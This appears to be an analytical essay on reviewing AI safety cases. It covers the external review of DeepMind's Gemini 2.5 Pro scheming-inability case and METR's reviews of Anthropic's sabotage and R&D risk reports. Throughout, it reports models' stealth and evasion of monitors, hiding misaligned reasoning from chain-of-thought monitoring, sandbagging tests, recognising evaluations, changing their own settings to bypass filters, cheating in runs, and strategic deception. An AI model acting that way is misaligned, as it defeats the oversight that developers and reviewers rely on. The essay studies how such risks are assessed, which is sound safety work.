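The experimenters should first rewrite all the findings in the same plain format, so that the judges cannot tell which method produced them. The judges would then score separately whether a reviewer found a flaw, identified the right part of the argument, and correctly explained the flaw's effect on the top claim. Reviewers will probably also find real flaws that nobody planted, and these should count if the judges agree.

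Suppose such an experiment has 20 planted flaws, the tree group finds eight on average, and individual scores have a standard deviation of three. Each group would need about 36 reviewers, or 108 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from eight flaws to ten at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an improvement as large as the one Porter and Votta found among professionals, 17 percentage points, would require only about 13 per group.

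Few organisations could recruit 108 experienced safety-case reviewers, but a first trial could use students. Porter and Votta's students found more faults than the professionals did, but nearly all the statistical comparisons between methods gave the same result for both groups. A trial with students would be less informative about flaws that only a specialist could recognise, such as a test that a capable model could deliberately fail undetected.

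## An external review of Google DeepMind's scheming inability case

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on safety cases for frontier AI, and the nearest evidence is a single review of a real case. In May 2025, Google DeepMind published an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, describes how six outsiders examined that argument using Assurance 2.0 and recorded their doubts as defeaters on DeepMind's claim tree.

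### DeepMind's argument

DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks abilities it would need to do severe damage, whatever its aims are. It did not try to show that the model has good aims, which would be much harder. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company's technical report, describes the two abilities. Situational awareness is the model's ability to find out and use facts about the setting it is running in. Stealth is its ability to get around basic oversight.

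In the reviewers' account, the tree runs roughly as follows:

- Top claim: the model could not cause severe harm in its deployment, even if it was misaligned.
  - Requirements claim: to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth and situational awareness.
    - Stealth requirement: it would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled people, because oversight stops everyone else and AI will face oversight at least as strong. (Evidence: "threat modelling and examples".)
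    - Awareness requirement: it would need at least basic situational awareness. (Evidence: expert consensus.)
  - Ability claim: the model lacks at least one of the two.
    - It lacks top human-level stealth. (Evidence: it did worse than people on proxy tests.)
    - It lacks sufficient situational awareness. (Evidence: it failed proxy tests.)

The logic is valid. If severe harm requires both abilities and the model lacks either one, the model cannot cause severe harm. The tree therefore contains two arguments, one about stealth and one about awareness, and either would be enough by itself. The layout makes this hard to see, because both requirements are in one branch and both sets of test results are in the other.

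DeepMind also listed its own defeaters. An AI system might act faster than people, have more chances to do harm, or have some superhuman skill that makes stealth unnecessary. The company might oversee the system less strictly than it oversees employees, partly to save money. The tests might be too hard or too specific, and the model might have failed some on purpose. Few people had taken the stealth tests for comparison. DeepMind nevertheless expected the case to hold in the near future.

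### What the tests found

There were five stealth tests and eleven awareness tests. In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and can resolve more tickets by breaking the company's rules, if an overseer does not catch it. The testers compare its score with those of people who did the same task. In most of the awareness tests, the model has to notice that its own settings are stopping it from completing a task, and change them. For instance, it might need to turn off a swear-word filter before it can write an angry email.

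According to *Gemini 2.5*, the model solved two of the five stealth tests and two of the eleven awareness tests, with 50 attempts at each. It never succeeded on eight of the awareness tests, and it succeeded 42% of the time on its best one. The testers also noticed that it often failed to reason through its situation or find a credible plan. They concluded that it was below the level at which DeepMind would want extra safeguards.

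The stealth results are less reassuring than the awareness results. On two of the five stealth tests, the model succeeded about 44% and 35% of the time, similar to the human success rates. The number of tests counted as solved also depends on the pass mark. If the model never succeeded on eight of the eleven awareness tests, it succeeded at least once on each of the other three, but only two count as solved. One of the reviewers' defeaters is that DeepMind set the pass mark arbitrarily.

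### How the reviewers worked

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the project for three months, for a total of about four person-months. That is slightly less than the 92 workdays spent on the argument about CERN's collider. The team had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluation, though some members had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind had little involvement. It clarified what the top claim meant before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

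The reviewers studied Assurance 2.0 and the CAE notation, and then each read DeepMind's paper alone. The team then examined the scope of the case, modelled the system DeepMind was making claims about, worked out several routes to severe harm, weighed the test results, read the literature DeepMind cited, and wrote counter-cases. Two members also searched for defeaters, each examining every element in one branch of the tree and then criticising the other's work. The reviewers do not report how many hours this search took.

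The reviewers spent much of their time filling in details the paper had left out. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind said the case covered "internal deployment", but not whether this meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind also left unclear whether "the model" included the tools, memory and other software around it.

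### The defeaters they found

The reviewers' published list contains 20 defeaters. They mark ten as doubts that DeepMind had already raised.

| Part of the tree | Already raised by DeepMind | New |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | 0 | 1 |
| What severe harm would require | 5 | 6 |
| Whether Gemini 2.5 Pro has those abilities | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

More than half of the new doubts concern what severe harm would require. DeepMind had questioned that branch of the argument too, but all five of its doubts were about whether AI systems resemble human employees. It did not ask whether oversight of human employees works well, or whether a model needs situational awareness to do harm. Someone who had built the tests around these premises might easily take them for granted.

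Three of the ten new doubts overlap, so the total is a little high. All three are partly about whether the model's surroundings might give it information or access that DeepMind expected it to get only through awareness. The numbering also skips two labels, which suggests that the reviewers dropped or merged some entries without recording why.

At least one of the new doubts goes too far. The reviewers object that the tests mainly examined the bare model, without the tools and other software that would surround it in use. But *Gemini 2.5* states that the testers gave the model extra software to help it reason, reflect and plan. A weaker doubt remains, because that software may differ from what DeepMind's staff use. DeepMind could have corrected the mistake quickly if it had taken a larger part in the review.

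### A top claim that is too broad

Read literally, the top claim covers accidents and misuse by employees as well as scheming, but the paper's argument is about scheming. The abstract is also worded more cautiously than the diagram: the models are "almost certainly incapable" in the abstract, but "could not" cause severe harm in the diagram. The reviewers attached a defeater to the top claim and suggested either narrowing it or adding arguments about the other routes to harm.

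Reviewers can find this flaw without special notation by comparing the diagram with the text, and the SCSC guidance already includes checking how the author has defined a claim. More importantly, the reviewers came to understand from DeepMind that the company had made the claim broad on purpose, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

If so, narrowing the claim would hide the main problem, the argument's heavy reliance on oversight. The defeater is on the right node, since the top claim is stronger than the argument supports. But a developer who read only that entry might change the wording and assume nothing else needed fixing.

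### The either-or step

DeepMind needed to show only that the model lacked either stealth or situational awareness. The reviewers doubted that this was enough. A model with stealth but no situational awareness might still cause severe harm if somebody gave it the information it needed, and a model with situational awareness but no stealth might do so if the people around it went along with its actions. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities.

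This would be much harder to show. Suppose each line of argument has a 90% chance of being sound, independently of the other. The chance that the case holds is 99% if either line is enough (1 − 0.1 × 0.1), but 81% if the case needs both (0.9 × 0.9).

The reviewers attached these doubts to the requirements claim, which is where the flaw would be. If a model can cause severe harm without awareness, then awareness is not a requirement, and showing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks it does not show that the model can't cause such harm. However, the reviewers recommend repairing the ability claim, which is in the other branch. A reader who looked only at the node with the defeater would not see why the other branch had to change.

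The repair also wouldn't be enough to support a top claim this broad. Showing that the model lacks both abilities would rule out harms that require at least one of them, but the reviewers also describe harms that require neither. For example, an employee might give a coding agent too much access, and the agent might then make a damaging change by mistake. DeepMind would still have to address such cases separately or exclude them from the top claim.

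DeepMind could also dispute the first doubt. Its definition of situational awareness includes using facts about the setting as well as discovering them. A model that could not use those facts might be harmless even if it were given them. Whether this reply works depends on what "basic" awareness means, and the reviewers complain that DeepMind never defines it.

### Oversight assumed without evidence

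The third doubt concerns DeepMind's claim that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". The diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph in the paper, which asserts that oversight has historically prevented all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company. DeepMind inferred that an AI system under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those employees.

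The reviewers identified three assumptions behind this comparison:

- Ordinary oversight has been enough to stop employees from causing severe harm.
- Companies will watch AI agents at least as closely as they watch employees.
- AI systems resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight.

DeepMind's own defeaters challenge the last two. The reviewers added a defeater against the first because DeepMind had assumed, without citing any evidence from practice, that oversight works. For example, the people who check an AI system's work may be tired or lack the context to recognise a problem, and several safeguards may share a weakness.

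This doubt removes support from the stealth requirement and, further up the tree, from the requirements claim and the top claim. It also affects the other branch, though no line in the tree connects the two. The stealth tests compare the model with people because DeepMind argued that it would need to match the best of them. If oversight is weaker than DeepMind assumed, a less stealthy model could be dangerous, and doing worse than people would no longer show that Gemini 2.5 Pro is safe. Software that traces defeaters upward would miss this, so a reviewer has to notice that both branches depend on the same threshold.

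Tracing also makes the doubt look more damaging than it is. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, an open defeater on the stealth requirement would leave the top claim unsupported. But if situational awareness is necessary for severe harm and the model lacks it, the model cannot cause severe harm, however poor the oversight. To undermine the whole case, the reviewers also needed good objections to the argument about situational awareness.

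DeepMind called the awareness requirement expert consensus and cited two works. The reviewers read both and found that one explains why a scheming model would need some awareness but doesn't specify how much. The other also discusses ways a model could go wrong without any awareness. This objection is strong if the top claim covers every kind of severe harm, but weaker if it covers only scheming.

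#### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The reviewers also looked for cases in which people had caused severe harm despite ordinary oversight, and they emphasise two:

- In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in the United Kingdom alone.
- In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

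Knight Capital's loss does not meet the reviewers' definition of severe harm, because it was less than $1 billion and they mention no deaths or injuries. The CrowdStrike incident does meet it, and one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind could reply that its claim was about its own oversight, which may be better than CrowdStrike's was. That reply would answer the defeater only if DeepMind described its oversight and gave evidence that it works.

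Both cases were accidents, so they count directly against the broad top claim, which includes accidents, but only indirectly against a claim about scheming. If people checking a change can miss an honest mistake, they could presumably miss a deliberate one too, but neither case shows how skilled a saboteur would have to be.

The reviewers mention a more relevant example only in an appendix. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion on positions that one of its traders had concealed. He worked under ordinary oversight, and the loss was far above the reviewers' threshold. One could still argue about whether his skill at concealment was exceptional.

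### How much the test results prove

Two of the reviewers weighed the test results using the approach behind confirmation measures. They published verbal ratings instead of numbers, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The possible ratings were strong support, moderate support, weak support, mixed or neutral, and evidence against.

| Claim | Support |
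|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the ability needed for real scheming | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on them than people | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic awareness | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro failed the awareness tests | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient awareness | Weak |

The support is weakest for the claims that matter most, those about what the model could do outside the tests. One reason is that nine of the eleven awareness tests require the model to realise that it must change a configuration file, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. A model could also fail all nine because it is bad at using tools or gives up too easily, even if it understands its situation well.

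The stealth tests are more varied, but the reviewers thought that only two of the five provided much support for DeepMind's claim. In those two, the model had to cover up something it had done or avoid being caught by a monitor, and a stealthy model should have done better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two tests on which it matched people are weaker evidence about stealth, because a model could also succeed by persuading a hurried person or by being fast.

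Examining the tests this closely produced useful findings, which DeepMind could act on by adding different kinds of test. The ratings seem to have contributed little. The two reviewers found it useful to look at the evidence from several angles, but described the outputs as "not directly useful" and recommended the exercise only if time permits.

### The three counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases. In each, they argue that DeepMind has not shown that Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm, though they do not claim that it will.

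One counter-case is that tests like DeepMind's cannot establish that a model lacks an ability. The reviewers give six arguments for this and consider any one of them sufficient. Some concern specific problems. For example, the awareness tests are similar to each other, and nothing checks whether a model is failing deliberately. Another argument is that no amount of testing from the outside can justify the confidence that safety engineers usually demand for systems that could cause severe harm, which the reviewers put at a failure probability of around one in a billion. This may be correct, but it applies equally to every frontier model. DeepMind could fix the specific problems, but it would need different kinds of evidence to answer this general argument.

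Another counter-case gathers doubts about oversight that are scattered across the tree. DeepMind does not specify who checks the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who has the authority to shut it down. People cannot read everything a fast model writes, and they tend to relax as they come to trust it. If AI systems also help write the software that monitors AI systems, the monitoring is not fully independent. Each of these points might seem manageable alone, but together they make a good case that DeepMind should have treated oversight as something to prove.

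The remaining counter-case is that testing a product is never enough without evidence about the organisation behind it. The reviewers ask how DeepMind ensures that it uses the version it tested, who checks the testing software, who can veto a deployment, and whether the people responsible are competent to judge. No claim in DeepMind's tree addresses these questions. This is the review's best example of a counter-case revealing a gap that a search through the nodes would tend to miss. But DeepMind may well have good answers that it did not publish, and a reviewer with better access could have asked for them.

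### What the reviewers noticed on first reading

An appendix to the review describes what the six people noticed before the structured work began. This is the closest the project comes to a comparison between reading a safety case and analysing it with defeaters.

Many of the problems that the team later developed were "immediately evident" on a first reading, at least once the members had pooled their notes. They could already tell that the safety case was incomplete. The members who spotted the most problems had more experience with AI, evaluations or safety assurance. The reviewers remark that if they had been working closely with DeepMind, they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found very early and asked for the missing information.

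This makes it harder to credit the notation with the review's findings. If experienced people saw many of the problems on a first reading, the six weeks of structured review that followed mostly elaborated on what they already suspected. This also fits the experiments on software inspection, in which expertise and a clear instruction to look for problems often mattered more than the procedure.

However, the team had spent the week before the first reading studying CAE and Assurance 2.0, so its members already knew to look for missing side claims, undefined terms and unanswered doubts. The method may therefore have helped them before they drew any diagrams. If so, that supports teaching reviewers to think about defeaters, but not necessarily making them record each one on a diagram. Six people also took part in the first reading, and a single reviewer would have noticed less. The reviewers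 did not publish their initial notes, so nobody else can count how many of the ten new defeaters were already in them.

At the end of the project, the team went back to those notes and found four significant points that it had never developed:

- The case is about whether the model is able to scheme, and does not consider how likely it is to try.
- It treats scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, when the ability may be partial.
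- A model does not need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
- The paper calls its argument an inability argument, but relies on human oversight as an argument about control would.

The third point is close to one of DeepMind's own defeaters. The other three do not clearly appear among the 20 defeaters, even though two people had examined every element of the tree. All three are about the approach as a whole, so they are hard to assign to a node. The fourth may be the most perceptive. If the model is safe only because people are watching it, DeepMind has to show that they watch it well, and tests of the model cannot show that.

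The team recovered these points only because it had kept a plain list of first impressions and checked it at the end. Porter and Votta's inspection teams also lost faults that individual members had already found. Anyone who uses defeaters should keep such a list, because people easily forget doubts that are hard to place on the tree.

### What the structured work added

The structured review seems to have made the reviewers' doubts more precise. They could identify the claim they doubted, show that the promised evidence was missing, separate the three assumptions and note which of them DeepMind had already questioned. DeepMind could respond to these points much more easily than to a general suspicion that it was too confident about oversight.

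Several of the most useful findings came from checking evidence. The reviewers examined nine awareness tests and found them alike, and they read the literature and found that it did not support the claimed consensus. Kelly's staged procedure also requires reviewers to audit the evidence, so a diligent team with an ordinary claim tree might have found the same things. Still, going through every element of the tree probably made the reviewers less likely to skip one.

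Another finding came from a model the reviewers drew of the whole system, rather than from defeaters or the claim tree. They drew it to work out what DeepMind's claims were about, and it had eleven components, including memory, tool access, monitoring and the people in charge. It helped them see how much of a real deployment the tests left out, although they understated how much software the testers had used.

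No second team spent four person-months reviewing the same paper without defeaters, so these judgements about cause are informed guesses. The reviewers were also not neutral. They set out to illustrate how Assurance 2.0 could be "successfully applied", and one of them, Robin Bloomfield, invented the method with Rushby. They also deliberately aimed to show that the model was unsafe to deploy, which is a sensible way to counter the authors' confirmation bias but gives reviewers a bias of their own.

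The study of CERN's collider was stronger in one respect, because CERN's experts judged each defeater. Nobody at DeepMind has publicly done the same for this review. Readers can check some of the doubts themselves, such as the mismatch between the diagram and the text. Others, including doubts about how well DeepMind oversees its models, depend on facts only the company knows.

### Whether DeepMind relied on the case

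The reviewers judged the case by the standards of a deployment decision. By those standards it lacks a great deal, including a hazard log and a target for acceptable risk. They acknowledge that DeepMind may have intended it as research. DeepMind cites the paper in its description of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but calls its approach to misalignment exploratory in its safety framework. If the paper was only meant to introduce some tests, it is rather unfair to criticise it for lacking a hazard log.

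Google DeepMind has since used the argument in practice. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) repeats the premise that severe harm would require basic situational awareness and top human-level stealth. The report describes the approach as new and sets no explicit criteria for how much of this risk is acceptable. It calls DeepMind's separate tests of whether models can automate AI research a more mature way to manage the risk.

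Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in limited circumstances. Google DeepMind nevertheless judged this tendency very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model lacked sufficient stealth and awareness. It solved one of four stealth tests and three of eleven awareness tests.

Whatever DeepMind intended in May 2025, by November it was using the same reasoning to interpret a worrying result about a model it was releasing. This makes the reviewers' objections to the requirements claim more important, because if a model shows some tendency to deceive, the safety case depends more on the argument that it could do no serious damage. The result also suggests that the first point the team failed to develop, about how likely a model is to scheme, deserved more attention.

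Timing is a further problem. DeepMind expected its original case to cover immediate successors for about four months. The review took three months and appeared almost a year after the case, by which time DeepMind had released a newer model. The reviewers add that the company is constantly trying to improve planning and other useful skills that would also make a model better at scheming. They recommend that a safety case specify what results would end it.

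DeepMind does not seem to have published a reply to the review. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe what the company's main technical safety team did over the previous two years. They say DeepMind still uses the stealth and awareness tests in its risk assessments, but do not mention the review.

Shah and Farquhar report that the team has worked with Google's security staff to build monitoring into the AI agents that the company uses internally. This work is directly relevant to the claim for which DeepMind had given no evidence. If the company measured how often the monitoring catches harmful actions in realistic trials, it could begin to answer the defeater about oversight, but they give no such figures.

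## Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports written without defeater notation

Anthropic publishes its safety arguments as prose reports, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of them. METR writes its objections in prose, without defeaters or a claim tree, so its reviews give some idea of what experienced critics can do without the notation the DeepMind reviewers used.

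The reports are already close to being claim trees. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has eight numbered claims, two of which have four subclaims each. Claim 7, that the threat modelling is sufficient, is the sort of completeness claim that Assurance 2.0 calls for. Anthropic also lists doubts, but in a separate section on limitations. One doubt, that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, bears on Claim 3.4, which is about what the alignment assessment shows. That claim begins more than 20 pages before the doubt, whereas a defeater would appear next to the claim it challenges.

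### What METR accepted and what it doubted

In its fuller reviews, METR rates each main claim on the quality of the reasoning, on whether Anthropic has explained its evidence adequately, and on whether METR agrees. It also grades its own objections as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's conclusion. A significant issue makes a claim meaningfully uncertain but doesn't change the conclusion, while a critical issue probably does.

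Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. Anthropic published the report with an internal review by two of its own staff and an external one, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, but raised three significant issues:

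- Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might have learned not to write down simple reasoning about misaligned goals.
- Opus 4 might recognise tests without mentioning it, in which case good behaviour in the alignment assessment would show less than Anthropic believed.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of future models.

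Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) again agreed. This time, METR was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. It also thought Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself, since the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. METR was more confident in the overall conclusion because people had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

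The August report led to a sharper disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public report described AI as speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

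### Sorting the objections

Most of METR's objections can be classed as rebutting, undercutting or undermining, though METR does not label them that way. The table gives examples from the 2025 and March 2026 reviews.

| Objection | Part of the argument it attacks | Kind | METR's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 may hide misaligned motives without ever reasoning about them in writing | The step from clean monitoring records to the absence of such motives | Undercutting | Significant |
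| With very expensive supporting software, Opus 4 might reliably do hour-long tasks | The claim that it is unreliable beyond tens of minutes | Rebutting | Minor |
| Opus 4.6 misbehaved in ways that the alignment assessment missed | The claim that it could not hide misaligned goals from the assessment | Rebutting | Significant |
| A scan of training environments for incentives to seek power failed to run on 4% of them | The scan results | Undermining | Minor |
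| Anthropic did not explain how it judged the difficulty of poisoning training data | An unsupported claim about that kind of sabotage | None of the three | Significant |

In the last objection, METR is asking for an argument. It has no particular reason to think the claim is false, but has no way to check it. In GSN, a reviewer could mark such a claim as undeveloped. METR has a separate heading for complaints like this, "adequacy of information", which may suit them better than any type of defeater.

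The third row shows how much the precision of a review depends on how the developer states its claims. Anthropic's Claim 2 about Opus 4.6 was that the assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals, and Claim 3 was that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. Claim 3 serves as a side claim. METR could therefore agree with Claim 2, since the assessment had found no such evidence, and direct its doubts at Claim 3. If Anthropic had left Claim 3 out, METR would have had to identify the assumption itself. Numbered claims made this precision possible, and a developer can provide them without using defeater notation.

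### Whether readers can tell what an objection affects

METR groups its objections by claim and usually quotes the sentence it disputes, so a reader can nearly always find the passage in question. One exception is a significant issue it raises with the Opus 4.6 report, that the evidence as a whole does not strongly support Claim 3. Anyone revising the report would have to work out from METR's other comments which evidence to improve.

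METR less consistently traces its doubts upward to the conclusions they affect. It explains that its doubts about the alignment assessment weaken three of Anthropic's eight pathways to catastrophe, because the arguments about those three rely on the assessment. But it also raises a significant issue with Claim 4, about the model's limited ability to reason without revealing its thinking, and does not say which pathways that issue weakens. It could weaken all eight, because Anthropic uses the claim to argue against sabotage risk in general. A tree that recorded which pathways depend on Claim 4 would resolve this. Some of the difficulty comes from Anthropic's writing. METR complained in 2025 that the report did not make clear which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would change the conclusion.

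METR's grades can also mislead a reader who takes them as a verdict on the argument. In spring 2026, METR examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several significant issues and no critical ones. Yet METR thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field after months of public use. Without that evidence, METR would probably have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers were not good enough.

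The grade therefore depends on everything METR knows. A board can learn from it whether METR is worried, but to learn whether the developer has made its case, the board must read the text, which is clear on that point. An open defeater has the opposite weakness, because it shows that the written argument is incomplete but not whether the reviewer believes the conclusion anyway.

### Access to staff and internal documents

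Perhaps METR's most useful discovery in 2025 came from questioning Anthropic about an assumption. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it expected to rely on in its assessment. One was that training had not penalised the model for mentioning deception or other misbehaviour in its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before answering. Such penalties may teach a model to stop writing about misbehaviour without stopping the misbehaviour. Anthropic first replied that the pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

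Nobody could have found this from the published report. The DeepMind reviewers worked mainly from a published paper, so they could not find out how the company oversaw its models.

Access also helps reviewers drop mistaken objections. Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen of METR's questions about the Opus 4.6 report led METR to withdraw two objections and downgrade another from significant to minor. The DeepMind team, by contrast, published at least one overstated objection that Anthropic could have corrected quickly.

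METR had other advantages. It had tested the models itself and had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, though its detection methods differed between the two. For the assessment behind its November review, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of two and a half people working full time, or roughly six person-months, compared with four for the DeepMind review.

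The two sets of reviews differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of notation. Comparing METR's reviews with each other would reveal more about the effect of access, because the organisation and the style of review stay much the same. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight.

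The reviews do show that expert critics don't need special notation to write objections that a developer can act on. Between METR's first and last drafts in 2025, the number of significant issues fell from six to three and the number of minor ones from 17 to nine, largely because Anthropic had addressed them. Anthropic's revisions to the Opus 4.6 report removed another two significant issues and six minor ones.

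METR's review was still methodical. Its checklist is close to a list of side claims, since each item is a condition that must hold for METR's reasoning to be sound. METR also gave every objection a topic and a severity, and kept a list of the objections it had removed. Advocates of defeaters recommend these practices, and METR followed them in an ordinary document.

### What redaction hides

METR had few complaints about redaction in the two sabotage reviews. Anthropic removed five passages from the public Opus 4.6 report, and METR found that publishing them would have added little to the public's understanding. But in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the November review, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

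Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), defended this to a parliamentary committee in a letter headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to give the committee the missing material, because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify.

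Defeaters would not show readers why an objection was dropped if the explanation stayed private. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR marks some objections "resolved by private correspondence". For example, it wanted Anthropic to explain why the model refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did. Anthropic explained privately, and METR dropped the objection. Readers learn that METR was satisfied, but not what the explanation was. On a claim tree, the objection would appear as a refuted defeater with no visible argument or evidence beneath it.

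A public reader's argument then also depends on METR having judged the hidden evidence well, and there are ordinary reasons to examine that claim. Bot Mutiny notes that one member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Until at least October 2026, Anthropic could veto METR's reviews of its risk reports, although METR reported no changes to its conclusions as a result.

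In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research. Brinsa quotes Anthropic's statement in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Someone with only the public version would have had no particular reason to attach a rebutting defeater.

### One objection as a defeater

METR's spring 2026 objections to Anthropic's survey of 16 employees are a good test of what a diagram adds. Anthropic asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 40% would give the same answer as one who thought it was 1%. METR pointed out that the answers were therefore compatible with any risk from 0% to 50%.

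A small tree of the argument, with this objection attached, might look like this:

- Top claim: there is very little risk that Opus 4.6 will cause a catastrophe by automating research.
  - Side claim: a model that cannot fully automate AI research poses very little risk of this kind.
  - Ability claim: Opus 4.6 is not close to being able to fully automate AI research.
    - Results claim: no employee surveyed thought it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. (Evidence: the survey.)
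    - Undercutting defeater, against the step from the results claim to the ability claim: unless employees who answered "unlikely" thought there was a substantial chance that it could. (Open.)

The diagram makes the right repair easier to see. Anthropic would need to change the survey question, and METR suggested adding an option such as a chance below 1%. Surveying 100 people would leave the defeater open, because they could all choose the same vague answer. A developer working through a list of comments might think a larger survey was enough, because METR also criticised the survey for having only 16 responses.

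The diagram also separates this objection from two others. One employee never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted this as a no. That undermines the evidence, and Anthropic could fix it by correcting the summary. METR also objected that AI could dramatically speed up AI research without automating all of it. This objection rebuts the side claim, and even a perfect survey would not resolve it.

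Later evidence supported the last objection. By October 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. So research had sped up a great deal without full automation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The side claim therefore needed an argument, though none of this shows that Opus 4.6 was dangerous.

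METR said in one sentence that the conclusion was right but the evidence for it was inadequate, and the translation loses that opinion. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, the open defeater leaves both the ability claim and the top claim unsupported, although METR agreed with both. Adding METR's outside evidence as a second argument would not help, because those rules treat alternative arguments as if both were necessary. The reviewer could replace the survey with the outside evidence, but that would be a different argument from the one Anthropic made.

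A doubt that has more than one effect is also easier to express in prose. Anthropic told METR privately about methodological problems in an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said the model was probably worse at this than the published results suggested. In a tree, this would be an undermining defeater against a single result, though a reassuring one. METR was slightly reassured about that ability, but it also became slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments, an effect that doesn't belong at any single node in the tree.
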